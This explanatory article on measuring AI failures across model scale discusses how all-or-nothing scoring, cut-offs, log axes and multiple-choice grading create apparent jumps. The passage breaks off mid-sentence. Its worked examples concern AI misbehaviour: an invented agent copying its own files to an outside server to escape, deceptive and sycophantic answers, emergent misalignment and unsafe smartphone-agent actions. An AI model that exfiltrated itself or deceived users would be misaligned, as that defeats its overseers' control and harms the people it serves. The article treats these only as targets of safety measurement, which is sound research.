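# How Metrics, Scale Axes and Curve Fits Make AI Failures Look Predictable or Sudden

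## What it means for a failure to change smoothly or abruptly with scale

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its size is the number of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers often build a family of models with the same design at several sizes, from about a billion parameters (1B) to several hundred billion. Larger models generally predict text better and can do more tasks. Safety researchers want to know how unwanted behaviour changes with size, such as deceiving a user, agreeing with a user who is wrong (sycophancy) or exploiting a flaw in the program that grades the model's work. They measure the failure rate, the share of trials in which a model shows the behaviour, at several sizes and plot it against size. If the points look regular, they extend the line to a model that nobody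 has trained yet.

Predicting a large model's failures from smaller models is useful because small models are cheap to train and test, while failures in large ones tend to be discovered late. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now catch misalignment only by auditing the finished model, when repairs are slow and expensive. Its benchmark imitates the developer's position by having forecasters learn from 12 weaker models and predict how 5 stronger ones will behave after further training. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) fitted a line to results from earlier GPT-5-series models and used it to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in real use.

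Some published failure rates fall as models get larger, and others rise. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of models acting as agents, the misalignment rate falls with size within one family, from 18.5% for GPT-5.4 nano to 14.3% for GPT-5.4 mini and 12.5% for GPT-5.4. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the rate of unsafe answers in the Gemma-3 family is 6.2% at 1B parameters and 14.5% at 27B. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reviewed many such results and interpreted them as measurements of different quantities that provide little evidence about "alignment" as a single property. Most comparisons in the review cover two to five model sizes.

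### The parts of a scaling claim

Any claim that a failure grows with scale depends on six decisions, which a study of emergent misalignment can illustrate. Emergent misalignment happens when fine-tuning (extra training) on narrow bad material, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. "Emergent" here refers to the spread from one subject to others, not to model size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reported that the problem is more severe in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity.

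They first defined what counts as the failure. Any fine-tuning can damage a model's behaviour a little, so they compared each model trained on insecure code with a twin trained on secure code and counted only the difference. They measured it on 240 unfinished sentences about topics such as deception and power seeking. The choice of items can change the result a lot. In the study that discovered the effect, the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards and 6% on the 48 they had fixed in advance. The difficulty of the questions can even reverse a trend. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's error comes from inconsistent answers rather than from one repeated mistake. As Qwen3 models grew, that share fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest.

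The metric is the rule that turns outputs into a number. Schreiber and Goldstein had each model complete every sentence three times, had another model score the completions from 0 to 10, and took the average gap between the twins' scores. Chen and colleagues used 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, each with one misaligned option, collected 20 answers to each question, and measured the share of answers that picked the misaligned option. A score out of ten can change when a completion is slightly nastier than before, while the share of misaligned answers changes only when the model picks a different option.

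Schreiber and Goldstein used parameter count as the scale axis, and even this required two judgements. Some of their models were mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for any one token, and for these they counted the total. For GPT-4o they relied on an outside estimate of 200B. Other researchers use training compute, or a capability score that summarises results on many general benchmarks.

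The trend also depends on which models are included. The researchers tested 13 models, from 4B to 671B parameters, and repeated the open models' fine-tuning with two seeds (random starting points). The correlation is mainly due to the models above 200B. An earlier study by Dickson and colleagues, which included no models above 32B, found a trend towards less misalignment in larger models, though it was not statistically significant.

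A correlation of this kind measures how well a straight line fits the data, so it involves a fitted curve even if nobody draws one. A straight line implies that severity rises steadily from 4B upwards. Schreiber and Goldstein also suggest a threshold, with consistent misalignment only above 200B. Both descriptions fit the same 13 points fairly well, but they give different predictions for a 150B model.

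The last decision concerns the interval, the range of values consistent with the data. With 13 points and a correlation of 0.67, the usual textbook approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.19 to 0.89, which includes both weak and very strong correlations. That interval describes the trend, while a prediction interval describes where one new model is likely to fall and is wider than the confidence interval for the curve. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) includes an interval in its finding that, across 18 open models from 3B to 671B parameters, the safety of robot plans improved with size at 0.45 times the rate of their feasibility (95% interval 0.34 to 0.55).

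### Loss, power laws and axes

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP. It grows with both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, so models that are far apart on a parameter axis can be close together on a compute axis. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Chinchilla, which has a quarter as many parameters as Gopher, another DeepMind model, but took similar compute to train.

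The quantity that follows scale most regularly is loss, the average penalty a model receives for the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For one token the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it: 0.69 if p was 0.5, and 0.11 if p was 0.9. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, write the usual pattern as

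L(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0,

where N is the number of parameters. The probability of a correct token is then exp(−L(N)), which creeps up towards 1 as N grows.

A power law is a relation of the form y = aN^b. Multiplying N by some factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor, at any point on the curve. Taking logarithms gives log y = log a + b log N, so the relation is a straight line with slope b when both axes are logarithmic. The straight line can hide how slow the change is. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) examines OpenAI's plot of loss against compute, where b is about −0.05. Halving the loss therefore takes 2^20 (roughly a million) times as much compute, yet the line on the plot drops steadily from one corner to the other.

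A logarithmic axis spaces values by their ratios, whereas a linear axis spaces them by their differences, so on a logarithmic axis the step from 1B to 10B is as wide as the step from 10B to 100B. Scaling plots nearly always need a logarithmic axis. According to Forethought, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took about 4×10^21, 3×10^23 and 2×10^25 FLOP to train. On a linear axis 20 centimetres long, with GPT-4 at the far end, GPT-3 would sit 3 millimetres from zero and GPT-2 would be indistinguishable from zero.

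But a logarithmic axis makes some steady trends look curved. Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023) uses the line Y = 25 + 0.3X, where Y is accuracy and X is size. At X = 1, 10 and 100, Y is 25.3, 28 and 55. These X values are equally spaced on a logarithmic axis, but Y rises by 2.7 over the first interval and by 27 over the second. The plot therefore appears to have a threshold somewhere after X = 10, although each extra unit of X adds the same 0.3 to Y.

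Charts also commonly make diminishing gains look steady. A straight line on a logarithmic horizontal axis means that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the input again, so the same data flatten out on a linear axis. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) adds that many such lines are the middle of an S-curve, which looks straight between about 20% and 80% and levels off outside that range. Failure rates are also limited to between 0% and 100%, so a straight-line rise or fall must eventually end.

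### Sharpness and unpredictability

Most of the later argument starts from a definition by Wei and colleagues, who called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". They traced the idea to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". They concluded from their definition that nobody could have predicted such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. In their plots, performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. On TruthfulQA, for example, which tests whether a model answers questions truthfully, the smaller Gopher models did no better than chance, and the 280B model scored more than 20% above it.

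Schaeffer and colleagues distinguished two properties in this definition, sharpness and unpredictability. A change is sharp if it takes place over a short range of scale, and unpredictable if a forecaster could not have said beforehand where it would happen. They went on to argue that the choice of metric creates most such jumps.

Whether a result looks like a sudden jump can depend on the axis used for model size. In a standard example recounted in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), a 6B model scored 1% on three-digit addition, a 13B model 8% and a 175B model 80%. On a linear axis, a straight line through the first two results reaches 170% at 175B, which is impossible but amounts to a forecast of complete success. On a logarithmic axis, the line reaches about 32%. The measured 80% is therefore worse than the first forecast and much better than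 the second. There is also no model in the thirteenfold gap between 13B and 175B, so these three points cannot show how sharp the change was.

A sharp curve can be predictable. Suppose the odds of a failure (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) are 1/256 at 25B and grow sixteenfold with each doubling of model size. The failure rate is then 0.4% at 25B, 6% at 50B, 50% at 100B and 94% at 200B. This looks abrupt on a plot, but a researcher who had measured the 25B and 50B models accurately, and who knew to extrapolate the odds, would have forecast the other two rates exactly. A similar approach has worked on real models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a law from Snell and colleagues that uses only small models to predict whether a capability will have emerged in models with up to four times their training compute.

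A failure rate can change smoothly with scale and still be hard to forecast. In *SSP-Bench*, the failure rates for Gemma-3 are 6.2%, 8.6%, 15.6% and 14.5% at 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, with no step larger than seven points. A straight line through the three smaller models, on a logarithmic size axis, predicts 17.5% for the largest, whereas the rate fell slightly. The one-point drop may be noise, but Canale proves that forecasts can fail even without noise. If the failures in a category are a sum of several kinds, each following its own power law, the total changes smoothly with scale. The fastest-growing kind can still be a negligible part of that total in small models, and a single power law fitted to those models then underestimates the total at every larger size.

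Whether a failure is predictable also depends on who is forecasting, from which models, how far ahead and with what tolerance for error, so calling it "predictable" means little without stating these terms. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, state them for a related quantity, the error of probes (small classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity). Fits to the smallest models of a family predicted the error for the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

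If a sharp rise in a failure has been forecast, developers have time to prepare. If a gentle rise has not been forecast, they will still see it as long as they test each new model and the steps between models are small. Safety researchers worry about sharp rises that nobody has forecast, where the last model tested looks harmless and the next one does not.

### Six invented models

An invented example will serve for working through these choices with exact numbers. Suppose that a certain failure takes ten steps. An agent that sets out to copy its own files to an outside server, say, must find the files, obtain a password, open a connection and so on. Suppose also that a model has the same chance of carrying out each step, whatever happened at the steps before. A developer trains six models, each three times larger than the last:

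| Parameters | Probability of carrying out any one step |
|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.20 |
| 1.5B | 0.35 |
| 4.5B | 0.50 |
| 13.5B | 0.65 |
| 40.5B | 0.80 |
| 121.5B | 0.90 |

On a logarithmic axis the models are evenly spaced, and the probability rises by 0.15 from each model to the next until the last, where it rises by 0.10. A straight line through the four smallest models correctly forecasts 0.80 for the fifth, but its forecast of 0.95 for the sixth is slightly too high. On a linear axis the first five models fall in the left-hand third of the plot, where the probability rises steeply from 0.20 to 0.80, and it then rises slowly to 0.90 over the remaining two thirds. On both axes, the probability that a model carries out a single step changes without a jump between one model and the next. The failure itself occurs only when a model carries out all ten steps.

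## How all-or-nothing scoring turns gradual change into a jump

Because the steps in the invented example are independent, a model's chance of completing all ten is its one-step probability raised to the tenth power. The 0.5B model carries out a step one time in five, so it completes the whole failure with probability 0.2^10, about one in ten million. The same calculation for all six models gives the third column here:

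| Parameters | Any one step | All ten steps | Average steps before the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.20 | 0.0000001 | 0.25 |
| 1.5B | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 0.54 |
| 4.5B | 0.50 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| 13.5B | 0.65 | 0.013 | 1.8 |
| 40.5B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 3.6 |
| 121.5B | 0.90 | 0.35 | 5.9 |

The four smallest models look harmless because even the largest of them, at 13.5B, completes the failure in only 1.3% of trials. A straight line through their four rates, on a logarithmic size axis, forecasts 1.4% for the fifth model and 1.8% for the sixth, but the actual rates are 11% and 35%. The ten-step rate rises most between the last two models, even though the one-step probability rises least there. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) expresses the same effect in terms of task length. By its formula, a model that gets 90% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 7 steps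 without an error, and a model that gets 99% right has the same chance of completing about 69.

The right-hand column gives partial credit, so it shows progress among the small models that the ten-step rate hides. But its scores also rise faster and faster, roughly doubling with each model, because a model reaches the seventh step only by completing the first six. A tester has to start the model at each step separately to see the steady rise in the second column.

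### From smooth loss to sudden success

Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in 2023 about the tokens of an answer. They started from the power law for loss, L(N) = (N/c)^α, under which a token is correct with probability exp(−L(N)). Suppose a test asks for a number that is k tokens long and gives a point only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

accuracy ≈ [exp(−L(N))]^k = exp(−k·L(N)).

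Asking for k correct tokens therefore has the same effect as multiplying the loss by k. Take a model family whose loss halves with each tenfold increase in size, and a four-token answer:

| Parameters | Loss | One token right | All four right | Average wrong tokens out of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1B | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 3.2 |
| 1B | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 2.2 |
| 10B | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 1.3 |
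| 100B | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.7 |

Between 1B and 10B, the chance of getting one token right grows by a factor of 1.5, while the chance of getting all four right grows by a factor of 1.5^4, or about 5. For an answer of k tokens, the ratio between any two models' scores is the ratio of their per-token chances raised to the power k, so the curve gets steeper in relative terms as answers get longer.

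Under an exact power law, lengthening the answer from one token to k tokens shifts the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic axis, by a factor of k^(1/|α|), without changing its shape, although people often picture the longer answer's curve as more abrupt. In the table, the factor is 100 for four tokens, so the four-token column repeats the one-token column two rows later. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) gives a factor of the same form for answers with k fields. The one-token curve also starts flat, but only among models too small for anyone to bother testing. Lengthening the answer brings the flat start and the rise into the range of models on the plot.

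The last column is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues call token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. If we count only replacements, its average is k(1 − exp(−L(N))). Each token adds its chance of error to the total, so an answer four times as long has four times as many errors on average at every model size, and the curve keeps its shape and its position along the model-size axis.

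### Cut-offs and multiple choice

A single score with a cut-off can produce the same kind of jump. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the reported rate as P(Z > τ), where Z is a continuous score that varies from answer to answer and τ is the cut-off. For example, suppose a judge rates the harmfulness of answers from six models on a scale of 0 to 100. Each model's ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the average rises by ten points per model, from 20 for the smallest to 70 for the largest. If ratings above 60 count as failures, the failure rates are 0.003%, 0.1%, 2%, 16%, 50% and 84%. With a cut-off of 40, the same ratings give 2%, 16%, 50%, 84%, 98% and 99.9%, so the steep part of the curve comes two models earlier. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares this to an athlete training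 to clear a one-metre hurdle, whose chance of clearing it rises sharply even though the height of their jump improves gradually.

Researchers use cut-offs like these to measure emergent misalignment. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the usual rule, in which a judge model rates each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence rule keeps gibberish out of the count, but it also means that a larger model may have a higher share of all its answers counted as misaligned merely because it writes more coherently.

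*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) checked how much the alignment cut-off matters by applying five different cut-offs to 509,453 answers that a judge had already rated. The paper examined how a further round of training changed misalignment. Nearly every run showed a reduction at every cut-off, but the average reduction was 1.6 percentage points with a cut-off of 20 and 6.7 points with a cut-off of 40. Anyone with the raw ratings can repeat this check for a scaling curve.

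Multiple-choice tests have a built-in cut-off. The usual grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other option, and 0 otherwise. Suppose five models of increasing size give the correct option on a two-option question probabilities of 0.40, 0.44, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.56. Their grades are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between the probability and 1, falls steadily from 0.36 to 0.31, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.19. The average grade on a whole test jumps only if many questions cross the cut-off at about the same model size. If the crossings are spread out, the average rises gradually, even though the grade on each question switches from 0 to 1.

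Failure tests that offer a misaligned option also turn gradual change into a jump when the tester always takes the model's most probable answer. A model whose probability of choosing the misaligned option rises from 48% to 52% then goes from never failing that question to always failing it. If the tester instead samples many answers, as Chen and colleagues did, the share of misaligned answers follows the underlying probability and rises by about four percentage points.

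### Which failures have this structure

The ten-step calculation applies to failures that need many things to go right for the model, such as copying its files to an outside server or keeping a lie consistent through a long series of follow-up questions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured a dangerous ability of this kind, using a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 would all have scored zero on an all-or-nothing metric, because the best single run completed 22 steps. Yet the average number of steps completed, at a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Later in 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a new version of Claude Mythos Preview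 completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. These attempts could use more tokens, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. The step count showed that models were improving, but nobody could have predicted from an average of 9.8 steps when a model would first complete the attack.

Many other failures involve a single decision, such as when a sycophantic model agrees with a false statement or a model picks the misaligned option. The reply may be hundreds of tokens long, but the formula for k tokens does not apply to it, because many different wordings would count as the same failure. The rate of these failures behaves like the "any one step" column, and a jump in it needs another explanation, such as a cut-off or a real change in the models.

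Some failures also count if they happen even once, such as revealing a secret during a ten-turn conversation. If the chance per turn is q, the chance over the conversation is 1 − (1 − q)^10. When q is 0.2, this is 89%, so a further rise in q hardly changes the result. Improvement looks sudden on this metric, because halving q to 0.1 only lowers the rate to 65%, while cutting it to 0.01 lowers the rate to 10%.

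### The three tests of 2023

Before 2023, the BIG-Bench team, which had assembled more than 200 tasks for language models, noticed that accuracy could jump on a task while loss improved smoothly. This suggested that the metric might cause the jump. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues turned the observation into falsifiable predictions and tested them in three ways.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first tested arithmetic, where the best-known jumps had appeared. Four GPT-3 models, with 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B parameters, multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy stayed near zero for the smaller models and then jumped. Scoring the same outputs by token edit distance made the improvement gradual. Larger test sets also showed that every model's accuracy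 was above chance, so the small models' apparent zeros had come partly from small tests. As answers got longer, accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as the paper's formulas predict.

The outputs of other model families were mostly not public, so the second test used published BIG-Bench results. If jumps came from the models, they should appear under any reasonable metric. Schaeffer and colleagues searched for them with an "emergence score", which divides the gap between a family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities included only 4 metrics, and two of them, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. The researchers argue that this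 share does not just reflect how often those two metrics are used, because BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways and the jumps are missing from the other metrics. For Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were available, they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score on tasks that had shown a jump, and the jumps disappeared.

In their third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. The error of small networks that compress and rebuild photographs fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, improved gradually at classifying handwritten characters, but the improvement looked sudden when the researchers gave credit only for getting several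 characters in a row right. The same scoring also produced a jump in a network that reads handwritten digits.

The arithmetic test is the most direct evidence of the three because it changed only the scoring, though it covers just two tasks and four models. The image experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, which the algebra had already shown, but they cannot establish that this happened in any particular language task. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that previously reported emergent abilities were likely a mirage, but that nothing in their paper meant large models could not have emergent abilities. They also pointed out that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some combinations would show a jump by chance.

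### Replies from critics

Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper that defined emergent abilities, accepted much of the evidence but thought it mattered less than people supposed. *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, which Wei wrote, argues that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but in Wei's view partial credit for it would be arbitrary and wouldn't help show whether the model can add. Wei thought a smooth metric would be valuable if it could predict the all-or-nothing score, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. In the 2022 study, loss improved among small models whose accuracy was still at chance, but the researchers could not use this to predict when accuracy would rise.

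The six invented models show why such a forecast is difficult even in ideal conditions. The straight-line forecasts of the one-step probability for the two largest models are 0.80 and 0.95. Raising these to the tenth power gives forecasts of 11% and 60% for the whole failure. The first is exactly right, whereas extrapolating the ten-step rates themselves gave 1.4%. The second is 25 percentage points above the true rate of 35%, because the one-step forecast was 0.05 too high. Researchers have since had some success with predictions from small models, such as the law from Snell and colleagues, so Wei's challenge is somewhat weaker than it was in 2023.

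Many real tasks, especially those that need reasoning, have several parts that must all succeed, so the sharp curve accurately describes the success people care about. A forecaster could predict that curve from the parts, but Barak objects in Windows on Theory that people often don't know how to break a task into parts until somebody has solved it. A precise forecast of a model's loss may therefore be little help in predicting which new tasks the model will be able to do. The same problem applies to failures. For example, a developer can list ten steps by which an agent might steal its own files, but the agent may find a way that takes four.

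The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) examines the 2023 figures one at a time. Some of the edit-distance curves are irregular rather than smooth. Edit distance is also a doubtful measure of arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, only one digit differs from the correct answer, 9724, but the model is off by 7,000. The plots with larger test sets use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest. The claim that the formula "qualitatively" matches the data was made without error bounds or statistical tests.

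The point about the logarithmic axis is correct, but it shows only that the rise was large. Schaeffer and colleagues could agree, because their formula predicts large rises and the two biggest of the four GPT-3 models differ 26-fold in size. The missing statistical tests are a more serious problem, because without them nobody can tell whether the formula would have predicted the 175B model's accuracy from the other three models' results or only resembles the curve in hindsight.

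Berti and colleagues also question the emergence score, because the 2023 analysis flagged a jump only when the score was above 100. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of only 8.5. The ten-step rates of the six invented models get 28, so this rule would have missed them, although they are a clear example of the jump that the theory is meant to explain. Such a strict cut-off makes jumps seem rarer than they are. The count based on Wei's hand-made list is unaffected because it does not use the score.

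By late 2026 few people in this debate held that the metric explains every reported jump or none of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that it explains some and not others, since researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous metrics and inside models during training. The algebra of 2023 is still valid, and is now a reason to check the scoring rule before believing in a jump.

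### When the steps are not independent

Both the ten-step calculation and the formula for k tokens assume that the steps succeed or fail independently. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that this is untrue but that the approximation still resembles the published curves. Without independence, if each of k steps succeeds with probability p, the chance that all succeed can be anywhere from 1 − k(1 − p), or zero if that is negative, to p. For the 121.5B model, that range is 0 to 0.90, and assuming independence gives 0.35. At the upper end, a model that gets one step right gets them all right, so the ten-step rate equals the one-step probability and there is no jump.

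In practice, agents seem to do better on long tasks than independence implies. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on office-style jobs done through software interfaces, both as single subtasks and in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks. If its successes were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-subtask chains (0.949^20), but it passed 72.7%. Across all the models, on the chains without suspected flaws, the pass rate was 74.4% against a predicted 41.4%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks the final answer and only the earlier steps that later ones depend on. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlated competence, since a model that copes with the early part of a job tends to cope with the later part.

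If the invented ten-step failure behaved like three independent steps, the same proportion as in GPT-5.5's chains, the six rates would be 0.8%, 4%, 13%, 27%, 51% and 73%. A developer would notice this steady climb by the second or third model.

Arbuzov and Dong (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only about 5% to 10% of the tokens in a long text depend on distant context and carry most of the risk of error, so the k in the formula should be far smaller than the length of the answer. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew an earlier suggestion that agents fail at a constant rate per unit of task length, after Gus Hamilton's analysis found that the rate falls as a task continues. An agent that succeeds on half of the tasks of some length would succeed on 0.1% of tasks ten times as long if the rate were constant, but on about 6% with the declining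 rate that Hamilton estimated.

Mistakes also cluster. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites repeated runs of one benchmark in which an agent that had made an unusual tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to make another on its next call. When a given number of errors is concentrated in fewer runs, more runs are error-free. According to the same paper, dependence between steps can also push the success rate below what it would be if errors were independent, for instance if completing one step makes a later one harder.

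This error usually makes a system look safer than it is. A developer who measures the success rate of each step separately and multiplies the results may greatly underestimate the chance that a long attack succeeds. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example with two steps, in which all attempts in a deployment succeed if a hidden condition holds, and otherwise they all fail. If the condition holds in 1% of deployments, tests of either step show a 1% success rate. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.01% chance that both steps succeed, but the true chance is 1%.

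Their main subject is repeated attempts, which the simple formula also ignores. The effect of retrying depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. Suppose the invented agent may make 20 attempts at individual steps in total, and keeps its progress when one fails. The six models then complete the ten steps with probabilities of 0.3%, 12%, 59%, 95%, 99.9% and almost 100%. The probability still rises steeply, but now between the 0.5B and 13.5B models, all of which looked harmless when one mistake ended the trial. If the agent can retry in real use, a test that stops at the first mistake can therefore put the jump at far larger models than those where it would actually occur.

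### The completed act and the tendency behind it

Wei's argument for the hard metric also applies to failures when the harm comes from the completed act. An agent that completes nine of the ten steps has not copied itself, so the rate of completing all ten is the right measure of how often copies will escape today. Some steps, such as stealing a password, are also harmful on their own. But the ten-step rate among small models is close to useless for estimating what the next model will do, because it is near zero both for a model that never tries and for one that tries constantly but almost always fails.

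Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, separated these cases for agents that operate a smartphone. They collected 700 moments at which the agent's next action could do harm, such as a page asking for payment when the user had asked only for a song, and classified each response as a safe action, an unsafe action or nothing useful. AutoGLM 9B took the unsafe action in 9.5% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 7.9%, so the two look similar when only completed harm is counted. But AutoGLM did nothing useful in 71.5% of cases. When it did take a safe or unsafe action, the action was unsafe 33% of the time, compared with 12% for Claude.

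Even the one-step probability of the invented models reflects both how often a model tries and how well it performs. Suppose all six models would try to copy themselves in 5% of trials, and the probabilities in the table describe how well they perform once they try. The rate of completed copying would then rise from about 0.005% for the 4.5B model to 1.7% for the 121.5B model, an increase of more than 300 times, though all the models try equally often. A developer who counted attempts as well as completed copies would find the 5% attempt rate in the smallest model.

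## When a continuous metric still jumps or resists prediction

Replacing an all-or-nothing metric with a continuous one does not always produce a curve that researchers can extrapolate. Multiple-choice scores, for example, are hard to predict even though they are calculated from the model's own probabilities by simple arithmetic. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced that arithmetic step by step in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The nine-person team included all three researchers who wrote the 2023 paper on metrics.

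### From the probability of an answer to a grade

Scoring a multiple-choice question begins with the log-probability of the right answer among everything the model could write next. Taking the exponential converts this to a probability. The tester then divides that probability by the total for all the listed options to get the right answer's share. Accuracy, the usual metric, depends only on whether that share is larger than each other option's share.

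The researchers tested five model families, none with more than 13B parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and their training compute within a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities keeps the models in the same order, so the rank correlation didn't change. When the score was the right answer's share of the probability given to all the answer choices, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and with accuracy even fewer did. The Brier score, which had smoothed out jumps in the 2023 paper, did no better than the share. Across all the benchmarks and families, the metrics ranked in this order at least 82% of the time.

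Most of the predictability disappears when the wrong answers enter the calculation. Here is an invented question with four options, answered by three models of increasing size:

| Model | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer | Other two together | Right answer's share | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 50% | 1 | 0.34 |
| Medium | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.010 | 36% | 0 | 0.71 |
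| Large | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.010 | 64% | 1 | 0.23 |

The right answer's probability quadruples from each model to the next, so its log-probability rises in equal steps. But the medium model picks the tempting wrong answer, whose probability has grown twelvefold. Although the Brier score is continuous, it gets much worse (higher) before it improves, because with several options it also adds the squared probability of each wrong answer.

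The probability a model assigns to the right answer often doesn't determine whether the model is marked correct. A model that gives the right answer 40% is marked correct if the other three options have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has the remaining 60%. In the real data, the probability on wrong answers tended to rise with the probability on the right one, but it could vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability on the right answer. Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem, because a shift between two wrong options affects the grade only when one of them is close to beating the right answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question, but they did not test whether such trends can be extrapolated.

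The same arithmetic applies to a test that includes a misaligned option. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 0.02 to a deceptive answer and 0.06 to the honest alternative, and a larger model assigns 0.01 to each. The deceptive answer's share of their combined probability doubles from 25% to 50%, but the probability that the model writes it when free to write anything halves, so two continuous metrics of deception move in opposite directions.

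### Tasks that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reported a different problem, in which a continuous metric stays flat for a long time and then starts to improve. The researchers trained more than 30 models, from 300M to 32B parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted the results against pretraining loss, the loss on this general text, models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did about as well as a larger one with the same loss.

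On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start. On the other four, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then performance climbed gradually. These four were exam questions in English (MMLU) and Chinese (C-Eval), and a set of math word problems in both languages. A reading test with a similar format to the multiple-choice exams improved from the start, so the format alone cannot explain the flat stretch. The researchers suspect that the four benchmarks are harder.

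To check whether the accuracy metric was responsible for the threshold, they rescored the two exam benchmarks with the probability of the right answer and with the Brier score. The threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of the four options 25% on every question. A model that always put 100% on option A would average 1.5, so it could halve its Brier score by spreading its probability evenly, without learning anything about the questions.

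Du and colleagues used this point against the 2023 paper, in which switching to the Brier score had removed the jumps on four BIG-Bench tasks. By their calculation, only the largest model beat an even guess on those tasks. The calculation depends on their assumption about how the 2023 paper scaled its scores, but the objection is good, because a smooth improvement from worse than guessing to no better than guessing is weak evidence about whether the model can do the task.

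They replied similarly to Xia and colleagues, who had found that the right option's probability improves smoothly on nearly all BIG-Bench tasks. The wrong options also become more probable, and the probabilities of right and wrong options separate only late in training. The right option's probability can therefore rise from the beginning while its share of the total probability across the options stays at chance.

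The curves that Du and colleagues found bend at the threshold and do not jump. A bend is enough to defeat a forecast, though, because a line through the models before it predicts chance performance for ever. A forecaster who knew the threshold could do better. For a fixed amount of training text, loss follows

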